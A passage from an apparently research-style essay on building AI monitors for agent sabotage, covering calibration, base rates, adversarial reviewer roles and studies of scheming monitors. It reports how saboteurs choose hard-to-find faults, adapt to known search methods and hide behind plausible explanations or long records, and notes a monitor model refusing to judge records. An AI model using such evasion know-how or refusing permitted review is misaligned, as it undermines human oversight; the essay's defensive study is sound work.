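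In the untrained group, analysts who judged the clues' usefulness better tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), but the ACH group showed almost no such link (−0.10). Mandel and colleagues speculate that the method directs attention to individual clues but then combines them badly. Their explanation fits the arithmetic of step 5, though they did not expect the result and want it replicated.

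Neither group did well. Random numbers would have been off by an average of 33 points, but an analyst who ignored every clue and repeated the tribes' population shares would have been off by about 10, less than half the error of either group. This suggests an AI monitor may gain more from a realistic base rate than from an elaborate way of listing clues.

### What other experiments found

The main favourable result comes from an experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues (2008), which Dhami and colleagues summarise. Lehner's team gave people evidence in stages, with later evidence supporting a hypothesis that had looked wrong at first. They measured how strongly people's confidence in their initial hypothesis predicted their reading of the new evidence. ACH weakened this link in people without experience of intelligence work, but not in experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin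 with. It did not seem to make people more willing to change their minds. The experiment had only 24 participants across four conditions, so neither the benefit nor its absence among the analysts is reliable.

Most later tests found no benefit. According to Karvetski and Mandel, Martha Whitesmith (2019) found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. In a legal version of the test, 191 law students investigated a suspect. Both those trained in ACH and those who had only read about cognitive bias asked more questions that could clear the suspect than could incriminate him. The two groups' estimates of his guilt did not differ, and only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix.

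Karvetski and Mandel's own experiment used vaguer evidence, closer to what investigators usually have. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to decide whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of the six cases had a background check with a verdict such as "likely", and claims from two informants with standard grades for reliability. Participants first gave the probability they attached to each phrase and grade, so the researchers could calculate what Bayes' rule implied from each person's own numbers.

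ACH did not bring people's conclusions closer to Bayes' rule. With or without it, the explanation they considered likelier matched the one Bayes' rule implied from their own judgments in roughly 65% of cases. Their probabilities, rescaled to add up to 100%, were also much too close to an even chance, differing from it by 13 points on average when Bayes' rule implied 33.

ACH also showed two signs of harm. The cases came in mirror-image pairs, which should have produced mirror-image answers. Answers within a pair differed by 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a small difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. An informant's claim that they judged no more likely to be true than false still moved their ratings about a third as much as a perfectly reliable claim would have. A monitor that made the same mistake could raise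 its estimate of the probability of sabotage because of clues it had rated uninformative.

The earlier experiment with Irwin also found that ACH did harm. People's probability judgements became less coherent after they used it. Averages of several people's judgements were more accurate before ACH than after it, and the gap grew as more people were included.

The bias that ACH is meant to correct may be less common among analysts than Heuer feared. In a more recent test, 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets chose between pairs of hypotheses, and researchers inferred from their choices which evidence they relied on. About 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH requires. Of those who weighed both sides, 98% changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with only a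 third of those who used contrary evidence alone. That last group had about nine people, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the result does not support step 5.

The layout of the matrix may also matter. When 161 staff and students at a British university tried similar tasks, those who saw the hypotheses as rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than those who saw them as columns, as in ACH. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read across and finish one hypothesis at a time. There is little reason to expect the same effect in a language model, because it does not read a page by eye.

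### Rescaling and averaging the answers

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' probabilities afterwards. The four tribes covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the total was usually far higher. The researchers replaced each set of answers with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% add up to 120%, so the correction takes 5 points from each.

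This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, a 35% reduction. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, a 61% reduction in total. Most of the benefit from averaging came with the first three analysts. Giving more weight to the more coherent analysts did not help. Dividing each answer by the total worked slightly better than the more complicated correction, with an error of 13 points.

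The improvement is real but less impressive than it sounds. Answering 25% for every tribe would have given an error of 13.5 points, which is also better than the average analyst after the main correction. Most of the gain from correction therefore came from shrinking inflated numbers. Averaging reduced the error of random answers by about as much as it reduced the analysts' error. However, the analysts did have some knowledge to pool, because averaging steadily improved their ranking of the tribes but did not bring random answers any closer to the right order.

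Rescaling would be easy to add to an AI monitor. The designer could ask for the probability of sabotage, honest error and every other explanation, then divide each by the total so that they sum to 100%. This would stop a monitor from rating both sabotage and honest error 80% likely. However, it would not supply a missing base rate, and averaging several monitors' answers would not remove any mistakes they share.

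Teaching analysts Bayes' rule may be another alternative to ACH. Karvetski and Mandel cite a study by Mandel in which analysts estimated the probabilities of two possibilities and then chose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the one they had called more likely. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, but consistency is one of the things ACH failed to improve.

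### Replies from ACH's defenders

Mandel and colleagues also compared how the two groups ranked the hypotheses, and the rankings were about equally poor in both. This comparison addresses an objection ACH's defenders could raise, that the method only ranks hypotheses and so it is unfair to score it on exact probabilities.

A better objection is that most of the analysts did not really use ACH, despite their training. Only five of the 25 ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, while 19 also counted evidence in each tribe's favour. Only one applied the same scoring rule to all the clues. The trial therefore measures the effect of training people in ACH and telling them to use it, which may differ from the effect of following it exactly.

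We can estimate from the published figures for the tribes what an analyst would have concluded by following the method. Suppose the analyst scores a clue −2 against a tribe if at most 10% of its members would match the man on that clue, and −1 if 25% would. Two of the clues, his employment and his social status, count against all four tribes, so the analyst drops them in step 4. Conda and Dengo then tie for first place with −3, and they are the two most likely tribes. If the analyst also gives −1 when 40% would match, Conda alone comes first, which is correct.

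The defenders have a point, since faithful use of ACH could have beaten most of the analysts here. But the method's answer depends on an arbitrary choice about 40%, and it is right partly by luck, because the clues alone slightly favour Acanda. An AI monitor would probably follow the steps more faithfully than a busy analyst, but it would then also reproduce the flaws of the scoring rule.

Defenders also say that the matrix leaves an audit trail, so a supervisor can see how the analyst reached a conclusion. This would be very useful for a monitor, because somebody has to check its flags. In the trial, however, nine of the 25 ACH analysts reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices, so a supervisor who read those matrices would have learned little about why the analysts chose the tribes they did. For a monitor, a program could at least check automatically whether the conclusion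 follows from the matrix.

Finally, the tasks were artificial. Analysts rarely receive exact percentages and a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues and Dhami and colleagues both reply that if ACH does not help with a neat problem, it is unlikely to help with a messy one. This is only partly convincing, because the task gave the analysts all four hypotheses and nearly everyone in both groups considered them all. ACH's first step, listing the hypotheses, therefore could not help. In real work, people may never think of the right explanation, just as they often don't think of deception until someone warns them.

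ACH could therefore still help a monitor that would otherwise consider only sabotage or only an innocent bug. The experiments give no reason to adopt its scoring rule along with its list of hypotheses. A designer could keep the first few steps of ACH, add a base rate for sabotage, and estimate how much more likely each clue is under one explanation than the other.

### Language models with structured techniques

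*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether techniques like ACH help language models think of explanations. It introduced HypoArena, a test with 988 cases from six fields. To create the cases, a model removed the conclusions from finished documents, such as research papers, company filings, reviews of computer outages and accident reports. The 15 models tested then had to propose hypotheses from the remaining facts and support them with evidence.

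In the baseline mode, each model answered in a single pass. In the agent mode, it could choose from 12 structured skills, including ACH, brainstorming and building a timeline, and use the results of one in the next. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and the researchers turned these comparisons into ratings similar to chess ratings. The best and worst entries were about 345 points apart.

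The table shows how the ratings changed when models used the skills, for the seven models whose overall ratings changed by more than 10 points. The scientific fields are biomedicine, machine learning and social science. The investigative fields are finance, computer operations and accident investigation.

| Model | All fields | Scientific | Investigative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +88 | +33 | +144 |
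| GPT-5.4 mini | +26 | +10 | +42 |
| GLM-5.1 | +19 | −34 | +72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −28 | −35 | −21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −39 | −69 | −10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −44 | −54 | −34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −58 | −101 | −15 |
| Average of all 15 models | 0 | −25 | +25 |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model but has little to do with how strong the model was without the skills. The weakest model, Kimi K2.5, gained the most, and one of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, lost the most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 7 points and GPT-5.4 gained 6, though both were about as strong as Opus.

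The skills lowered the ratings of 12 of the 15 models in the scientific fields but raised those of 11 in the investigative ones. This may be because scientific cases asked for a single hypothesis, while investigative cases allowed several. Techniques for laying out alternatives should help more when the model can submit them all. Kimi K2.5 accounts for much of the average gain in the investigative fields, but the other 14 models still gained about 16 points on average.

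This is mildly encouraging for monitors, since reviewing an agent's work is more like investigating an outage than planning a biology experiment. But ACH was one of 12 skills, and the models chose which to use, so the results don't isolate ACH's contribution. The comparison also relies on one judge model. That judge's rankings agreed closely with those of human experts in three of the fields, but the researchers checked only the baseline answers with a second judge.

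Proposing hypotheses is also a very different task from detecting sabotage. The judge rewarded answers that were well grounded, insightful and, in the investigative fields, broad and varied, but it did not score whether the hypotheses were true. A model could earn a high rating by offering four plausible causes of an outage, even if three were wrong. A monitor that similarly listed sabotage among four plausible causes of every bug would not help anyone decide which bugs to investigate.

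A monitor could also fail in the opposite way. In several transcripts that Zhong and colleagues inspected, particularly in agent mode, models came up with many explanations and then left most of them out of the final answer. A monitor that did this might consider sabotage, find some support for it, and still report only an honest mistake.

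## Confidence scores, thresholds and rare events

Many monitors report a probability of sabotage, and someone else chooses the cut-off for action. An adversarial role can distort these probabilities even if the monitor ranks the items in the same order, and the distortion matters most when sabotage is rare.

### How a changed expectation moves the scores

If a role only makes the monitor expect more sabotage, it multiplies the prior odds of sabotage by the same factor for every item. By Bayes' rule, this adds the same constant to every item's log-odds. If the role triples the prior odds, the constant is ln 3, or about 1.10.

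| Neutral score | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after the odds triple | 2.9% | 25% | 75% | 96.4% |

Suppose an adversarial role triples the odds of sabotage that a monitor assigns to each item, so that a score of 10% becomes 25%. The ranking of the items and the AUC stay the same, but the calibration changes. If the neutral scores were calibrated, only 10% of the items that now score 25% are sabotage. If the neutral scores understated the odds by a factor of three, the role makes the monitor calibrated. Whether a role helps or harms calibration therefore depends on the size and direction of the monitor's original error.

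The constant can be large. Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is sabotage, but the prompt leads the monitor to assume that half of all items are. The monitor then adds ln 999, or about 6.9 nats, and an item with a 1% chance of being sabotage gets a score of 91%.

### Two common measures of calibration

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) gives the formulas for the two usual measures. To find the expected calibration error (ECE) of a monitor, we sort its N scores into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of items there that are sabotage:

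ECE = Σ (items in bin / N) × |share of sabotage in bin − average score in bin|

The Brier score is the average squared distance between each score p and the outcome y, which is 1 for sabotage and 0 for honest work:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Zero is the best value for both the Brier score and ECE. The Brier score also improves when a monitor better separates sabotage from honest work, while ECE measures only calibration.

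Neither shows whether a role shifted the threshold or damaged discrimination. In a hypothetical set of 100 items, 20 are sabotage. The neutral monitor gives a score of 10% to 80 items, of which 8 are sabotage, and 60% to the other 20, of which 12 are. One role multiplies the odds by 3.5, which raises the two scores to 28% and 84%. Under each of two other roles, the monitor gives every item the same score and so cannot discriminate at all.

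| Monitor | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 0.75 | 0 | 0.120 |
| Role that multiplies the odds by 3.5 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.157 |
| Role that scores every item 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Role that scores every item 39% | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.196 |

ECE doesn't separate the role that kept the ranking from the one that scores everything 39%, and it is perfect for a monitor that scores everything 20%. The Brier score is almost the same for the second and third monitors, although the second only needs its scores corrected and the third is useless.

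*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) divides the squared error that the Brier score measures into three parts. Outcome noise is error that no score could remove. Score insufficiency comes from giving the same score to items with different probabilities of the outcome, and mapping error comes from attaching the wrong probability to a score. In the example, mapping error accounts for 0.037 of the second monitor's Brier score of 0.157 and none of the third's 0.160. Recalibration can remove only mapping error, so it would lower the second monitor's Brier score to 0.120 and leave the third's unchanged.

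### How models use a stated base rate

Real models may not add the constant that Bayes' rule requires. In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were by an AI. The score was the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". The experiment used six base models, trained only to predict text, and the versions their developers had trained further to act as assistants.

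The stated shares of 20% and 80% were compared 72 times, across models, texts and orders of the answer options. In most comparisons, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under at least one of the prompts, which left the criterion little room to move. In the other 14, the criterion always moved reliably, while d′ moved reliably in 3 and its average change across all 14 was only 0.10. This is close to what signal detection theory predicts, but many of the models were near chance on this task, so their d′ had little room to fall.

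The size of the shift varied widely between models. Raising the share from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so Bayes' rule would add ln 16, or 2.77 nats, to the log-odds for every text. The base models added between 0.18 and 1.40 nats, while five of the six assistant models added between 3.67 and 10.93. The largest of these shifts multiplies the odds by about 56,000 instead of 16. The assistant models' shifts were larger partly because these models gave more extreme scores in general.

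The base models shifted the scores of nearly all texts by the same amount, as the theory requires. The assistant models shifted some scores much more than others, which can change the ranking. Wording also affected the size of the shift, which fell from 10.65 nats to 5.61 in one assistant model, Gemma 3 4B, when the sentence named the human share first. So telling a monitor the true base rate is unlikely to make its probabilities correct, even though it needs a realistic base rate.

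*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested models on refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones, a task they do much better. Across 13 models, average d′ was about 2.4. Prompts that stressed refusal gave a c of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering, and every model was readier to refuse under the first kind. Spelling out when to act and what to do in doubtful cases lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ hardly changed (2.36 to 2.41). Some kinds of prompt affected d′, but the choice of model affected it far more. These results make weak detectors a less likely explanation for the pattern, although refusing a request is not the same as reviewing someone else's work.

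### Overseers that read a record of the work

Material attached to the work can move the monitor's threshold even when its instructions stay the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check an assistant's restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria, such as price and service. Half of the recommendations failed one criterion, and the models could always see a customer review that revealed the fault. The researchers varied the record of how the assistant had supposedly reached its recommendation, and whether each review named the restaurant it described. The fullest record also claimed that the assistant had rechecked one criterion. When the recommendation was faulty, this was the criterion it failed.

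These are the pooled results when the reviews did not name the restaurant they described:

| Record shown | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Check of each criterion | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Check of each criterion, plus the extra claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

A record of careful checking made the overseers reject more correct recommendations, although it might have been expected to reassure them. The researchers conclude that the record shifted the overseers' criterion for rejecting a recommendation but did not change their ability to tell faulty recommendations from correct ones, measured by d′. The false alarms are good evidence that the criterion shifted. The evidence that discrimination stayed the same is weaker, because the overseers missed only about 4 of 285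 faulty recommendations without a record and none with the fullest record, so the d′ values depend on a handful of answers.

Chen and colleagues also counted "right-reason" hits, in which the overseer named the criterion that the recommendation broke. These made up 98.1% of hits, so the overseers were finding the real faults, unlike the code reviewer that often flagged vulnerable functions for flaws that didn't exist. This measure is useful, but it covers only faulty items, so it doesn't reflect false alarms. The share of right-reason hits stayed at about 98% while false alarms rose by half.

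The effect varied a lot between models. Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no record and 96% with the fullest record, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 percentage points. Labelling each review with its restaurant lowered Qwen's rate from 96% to 65%.

Qwen's stated confidence was almost no help in spotting these errors. It averaged 94.4 out of 100 when Qwen wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so a rule that ignored low-confidence rejections would have removed few false alarms. Gemma 3 27B's confidence was more informative, since it was 15.7 points lower when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation.

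### Calibration under an adversarial role

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models an adversarial role and measured their calibration. Neither Laubrock nor Chen and colleagues used such a role. Each of three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, then reviewed its own proposed changes and estimated the chance that each one worked. The ordinary prompt asked for a review and a probability. The adversarial prompt included the sentence "Your job is to find problems" and an instruction to look for flaws before giving the estimate. Reviewers could read the code but not run it.

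The table shows results for the ordinary prompt and then the adversarial one. The overestimate is the average estimate minus the share of changes that worked.

| Model | Changes that worked | Overestimate (points) | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 39 → 26 | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 55 → 40 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
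| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 34 → 20 | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

The adversarial role improved ECE and the Brier score for all three models. However, without the role the reviewers had greatly overestimated the chance that a change was correct, and most changes were faulty, so almost anything that lowered their estimates would have helped. Even with the role, their Brier scores were worse than those of a reviewer that ignored the code and always gave the true success rate (0.23, 0.17 and 0.20).

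To find out whether the role added information, the researchers compared how far it lowered the estimates for working and faulty changes. The drops were nearly equal for GPT, at 11 and 12 points respectively. When they recalibrated GPT's ordinary estimates instead, ECE fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial prompt. This comparison slightly favors recalibration, because they did not recalibrate the adversarial estimates and because a reviewer this weak can reach a low ECE by scoring almost everything near 35%. Still, it shows that GPT didn't need the role to become better calibrated.

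The role may have done more for the other two models. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on faulty changes and 8 on working ones, and Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. The difference between faulty and working changes was not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.09 and 0.18). In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. An adversarial reviewer noticed that another function would still leave out the new field and gave it 25%, and the fix failed. This looks like a benefit of searching harder, since adversarial reviews took nearly twice as many steps (23.4 against 12.7) and cost more than twice as much. An ordinary reviewer told to take as many steps might have found the same fault.

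The calibration gains probably wouldn't carry over to rare sabotage, because between 65% and 78% of the changes in this experiment were faulty. If only 0.1% of items were sabotage, a role that raised the average estimate by 10 percentage points would make that estimate about a hundred times the true rate.

Strictness can also make a reviewer less accurate when most of the work is sound. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers. A "Strict" persona cut Phi-4-mini's accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7% by making it mark correct answers as wrong. The accuracy of a stronger judge, Qwen3-14B, barely changed under any of six personas, although that result comes from a test with very short answers.

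### One case of sabotage in a thousand

The earlier worked example compared a neutral monitor with a monitor given a role that only lowered its threshold. The neutral monitor caught 60% of sabotage with a 5% false alarm rate, and the lower threshold raised those rates to 80% and 14.5%. Suppose each monitor reads 100,000 items, of which 100 are sabotage.

| | Neutral prompt | Role that lowers the threshold |
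|---|---|---|
| Sabotage caught | 60 | 80 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 14,486 |
| Alerts per real catch | 84 | 182 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 1.2% | 0.5% |

By Bayes' rule, an alert multiplies the odds of sabotage by the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. This ratio is 12 for the neutral monitor and about 5.5 for the one given an adversarial role. For half of all alerts to be correct, it would have to be 999, so a monitor that caught 60% of sabotage could flag only 0.06% of honest work. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) describes the same limit in tools that predict violent re-arrest, where the base rate is 2–5%.

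The average of 182 alerts per catch understates what the role costs. It catches 20 more saboteurs' changes and raises about 9,490 more false alarms, or roughly 475 for each extra catch. In general, the lower threshold is worth choosing if

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > (honest items / sabotaged items) × (rise in false-alarm rate / rise in hit rate)

The right side here is 999 × 0.095/0.20, or about 475 extra false alarms for each extra catch. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to dismiss, each extra catch requires about 79 hours of work. That may be worthwhile for code that controls access to a bank's accounts, but not for code that formats a report.

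This calculation depends mostly on the base rate. Chen and colleagues estimate that their more elaborate record, which lowered misses from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%, would be worth using if a miss were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. That estimate assumes that half the items are faulty. If only one in 1,000 were faulty, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful.

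The lower threshold also gives reviewers more alerts to check. If they can handle only 5,055 alerts, the number that the neutral monitor produces, and choose them at random from the role's 14,500, they will find about 28 cases of sabotage instead of the 60 they would find with the neutral monitor. If a more careful monitor is accurate and inexpensive to run, it could read all 14,500 alerts and pass only the most suspicious to people, as auto mode's second stage does for commands that the first stage flags. With that second check, it is worth accepting many false alarms from a first stage that misses little sabotage.

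### Recalibrating and comparing at equal false alarms

A fair comparison of two prompts first removes any difference in their thresholds. Suppose a role triples the odds of sabotage that a monitor assigns to every item, and the monitor flags anything above 50%. It will flag exactly the items that the neutral monitor scores above 25%. Lowering the neutral monitor's threshold to 25% would therefore produce the same flags without a change of prompt.

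To make the probabilities usable, the designer recalibrates each prompt separately on items with known labels. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence could help to rank their attempts, but needed this step before anyone could read it as a probability. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes two common methods. Platt scaling fits a curve to the raw scores s:

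p = 1 / (1 + exp(A × s + B))

If s is the monitor's log-odds, then A = −1 and B = ln 3 exactly undo the effect of a role that tripled the odds. Isotonic regression instead fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It can correct more complicated errors but needs more data. *NEXUS* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that use tools, applies Platt scaling to its risk scores and reports an ECE of 0.013 on 128 test cases.

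Labelled test sets usually contain far more sabotage than real work does. After calibrating on a set that is half sabotage, the designer can adjust for a base rate of 1 in 1,000 by subtracting ln 999 from the log-odds, which turns a score of 91% into 1%. This is safer than describing the base rate in the prompt, because models respond erratically to such descriptions. The designer still has to guess the base rate and assume that the sabotage in the test set resembles real sabotage.

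Recalibration keeps the order of the scores, apart from any ties it creates, so it can't improve discrimination. To compare discrimination, the designer sets each prompt's cut-off to give the same false-alarm rate and sees which prompt catches more sabotage. The designer needs only honest work to set the cut-offs. Honest work is plentiful, and its scores don't depend on the base rate. According to *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026), a cut-off at the k-th highest score among n harmless items gives an average false-alarm rate of k/(n + 1) on new items. With 9,999 honest items, a cut-off at the tenth highest score gives an average rate of 0.1%.

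The next table applies this to the earlier example. The neutral monitor and the role that only lowers the threshold both have a d′ of 1.90, so they share a column. The other role raises d′ to 2.49. The alert figures are based on 1 item in 1,000 being sabotage.

| False-alarm rate | Hits, d′ = 1.90 | Hits, d′ = 2.49 | Alerts per catch, d′ = 1.90 | Alerts per catch, d′ = 2.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
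| 5% | 60% | 80% | 84 | 63 |
| 1% | 33% | 56% | 31 | 19 |
| 0.1% | 12% | 27% | 10 | 5 |

A real gain in discrimination matters more as the allowed false-alarm rate falls. At 5%, the better role catches a third more sabotage than the neutral prompt, and at 0.1% it catches more than twice as much. But the equal-variance model is least trustworthy at rates this low, so a designer should measure the hit rate there directly instead of calculating it from d′.

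Some monitors make this comparison difficult. In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, nearly all of Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, and no cut-off can separate items with the same score. A monitor that answers only yes or no has no cut-off to move, but running it several times on each item and counting the flags gives a rough score. Mazaheri and Mazaheri took eight answers per item from their verifiers because one answer per item might not reveal a small change in how readily a model flags something.

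An earlier repair made the verifiers more lenient, so a cut-off probably suits only the prompt and context in which the designer measured it. If the monitor later reads each item after a history of earlier reviews, its false-alarm rate may change even if its role stays the same. The designer then has to reset the cut-off using honest work with the same kind of history.

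## From code review to sabotage: what carries over and how to test it

Most of the evidence so far comes from ordinary faults, such as bugs in open-source code, wrong answers to maths problems and errors in data. Sabotage differs in that it is intentional and rare, its signs are scattered through a long record of an agent's work, and the agent can offer an innocent explanation. Each difference should make some parts of an adversarial role more useful and others less useful.

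### How sabotage differs from an ordinary fault

A saboteur picks faults that reviewers are likely to miss. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, measured how hard this makes detection. A researcher carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and also produced 12 sabotaged versions with false conclusions. Twenty-five human auditors judged the records. They had 90 minutes per record, could use AI models and rerun experiments, and knew that each record had a 50% chance of containing sabotage. Their AUC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so they may have done no better than chance. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.74 and 0.73 without running any experiments.

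More suspicion would not have helped the human auditors much. If they had flagged every record they thought at least 54% likely to be sabotaged, they would have caught 51% of the sabotage and flagged 31% of the honest work. A cut-off of 30% would have caught 82% of the sabotage but flagged 73% of the honest work. Their main difficulty was finding the faults. They fully identified a planted fault in only 17% of the cases where they could have. In one record, four of five auditors fully identified one serious fault, but all five missed two others. A monitor might miss fewer faults if its role made it keep searching after finding the first one.

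A saboteur can also adapt to the search. The researcher had rated how easy each attack would be to find, and no human or AI auditor identified any fault in the two attacks rated hardest. The humans' AUC for those attacks was still 0.75. They may have sensed a problem they couldn't locate, but two attacks are too few to tell. Deliberate sabotage is therefore a reason to prefer a search procedure to general suspicion, but the procedure may lose much of its value if the saboteur knows it.

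When sabotage is rare, lowering a monitor's threshold for raising a flag produces more false alarms for each real case it catches. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found no unprompted sabotage in tests of four Claude models, and misbehaviour was rare even in the tempting scenarios of *Gram*. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that, at a base rate of 1%, only about 1.6% of their auditors' flags would be correct with a cut-off of 50%. Telling a monitor to expect sabotage is therefore less useful than telling a code reviewer to expect bugs. Improving the monitor's search is more useful when sabotage is rare, because getting better at telling sabotage from honest work matters most when the false-alarm rate has to be low.

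When records are long, searching for facts also works better than looking for suspicious behaviour. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built pairs of records from a bank-transfer task. The records in each pair differed only in whether the agent broke the rules, and the researchers padded many of them with harmless steps. Given a general instruction to look for suspicious behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the malicious and harmless versions nearly the same average score when records exceeded 50,000 tokens. The researchers then had one model extract facts under a neutral description of its job and another judge only those facts. For most kinds of violation, this raised the gap between the average scores to more than 1.5 points on a five-point scale.

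The neutral description may not explain the improvement, because the researchers also wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, which told the model where to look. The description did solve the problem of refusals, which an adversarial role could worsen. Claude Haiku 4.5 had refused to judge between 80% and 100% of the records for one kind of violation, apparently because it treated the question as a request for help with a crime. But the second model sometimes failed to recognize a harmful pattern from the neutral facts.

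A monitor that simply disbelieves innocent explanations will flag honest agents as well as saboteurs, because both explain their actions. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with the user's. Their monitors often missed scheming that came with a plausible technical reason, but often caught it when an agent's account didn't match what it had done. Telling a monitor to argue against an agent's explanations should therefore help if it makes the monitor check them against the record of the agent's actions, and do little good otherwise.

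### Monitors tested on malicious behaviour

Some studies have tested monitors on deliberate harm directly. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) tested language models as supervisors of teams of three people and an AI assistant in a 25-round trivia game. The assistant helped for ten rounds and then worked against the team. The supervisors could read the chat and see how much the players trusted each teammate, but could not see the questions. OpenAI's o3 correctly classified 82% of ten-round stretches as helpful or malicious, and GPT-4.1 81%. GPT-4o, at 51%, did no better than chance. With only 50 stretches, these figures have a margin of error of at least ten points.

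When the supervisors saw one round at a time, every model without extra training called every round helpful. Musaffar and colleagues call this a "benign bias". After training on 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1-mini caught every malicious round, with a false-alarm rate of about 18%. Single rounds may therefore contain usable evidence. However, the malicious rounds always came last, so the model may have partly learned to recognise the later stages of a game.

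An adversarial role could push such a monitor to flag something, but asking for a score would probably work better. Storf and colleagues compared yes-or-no verdicts with suspicion scores from 1 to 10. They measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false-alarm rate of 20%, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0.1 is guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 0.27 with single yes-or-no verdicts and 0.905 with the ten-point scale.

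Storf and colleagues also ran the largest comparison of prompts on this kind of data. They selected among 15 prompts using artificial records, then tested prompts on 7,500 records of agents working in real software environments. In half of these, the agent had completed a secret harmful task. The simplest prompt was "Give a suspicion score (between 1 and 10) for the AI agent transcript." With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, this prompt scored 0.735 on the same measure, while a version the researchers refined by hand scored 0.895.

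This is good evidence that a prompt can improve the detection of deliberate harm, because a threshold shift alone could not raise this score. But it is not evidence that an adversarial persona helps, because the simplest prompt already includes a question about suspicion and none of the three prompts Storf and colleagues recommend gives the monitor a persona. The refined prompt adds a definition of scheming, a list of signs, an instruction to look for patterns across several decisions, and examples of harmless behaviour. These additions resemble a search procedure and a way of weighing explanations.

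The researchers repeated the comparison with the open model Kimi K2.6. The table gives its scores in each of the five environments.

| Environment | Untuned prompt | Best of 15 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 0.977 | 0.993 |
| Digital assistant tasks | 0.731 | 0.990 |
| Cloud configuration | 0.922 | 0.937 |
| Code for running or evaluating models | 0.433 | 0.749 |
| SHADE-Arena | 0.479 | 0.784 |

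The improvement appears within every environment and is largest where the untuned prompt did badly. Some of it could come from fewer tied scores, since a ten-point scale gives many records the same score and a prompt that separates them can improve the ranking. The SHADE-Arena figures exclude the 45% of records that were too long.

Storf and colleagues also tried more refinement by hand, automatic prompt optimisation and, for Kimi, training on labelled examples. Most attempts did no better than choosing the best of the 15 prompts. Changes that fixed one kind of error often caused another. The researchers observed that an instruction such as "Be more suspicious of file deletions" affects the monitor's suspicion of all records, though they did not measure that effect separately.

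A prompt can also do worse on a new kind of task. The best monitor in *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors*, an earlier project, had an AUC of 0.993 on the data used to select it and 0.939 on a different set of programming tasks. Its prompt described the monitor as an expert at detecting scheming, but the project compared only whole prompts, so the effect of that description is unknown.

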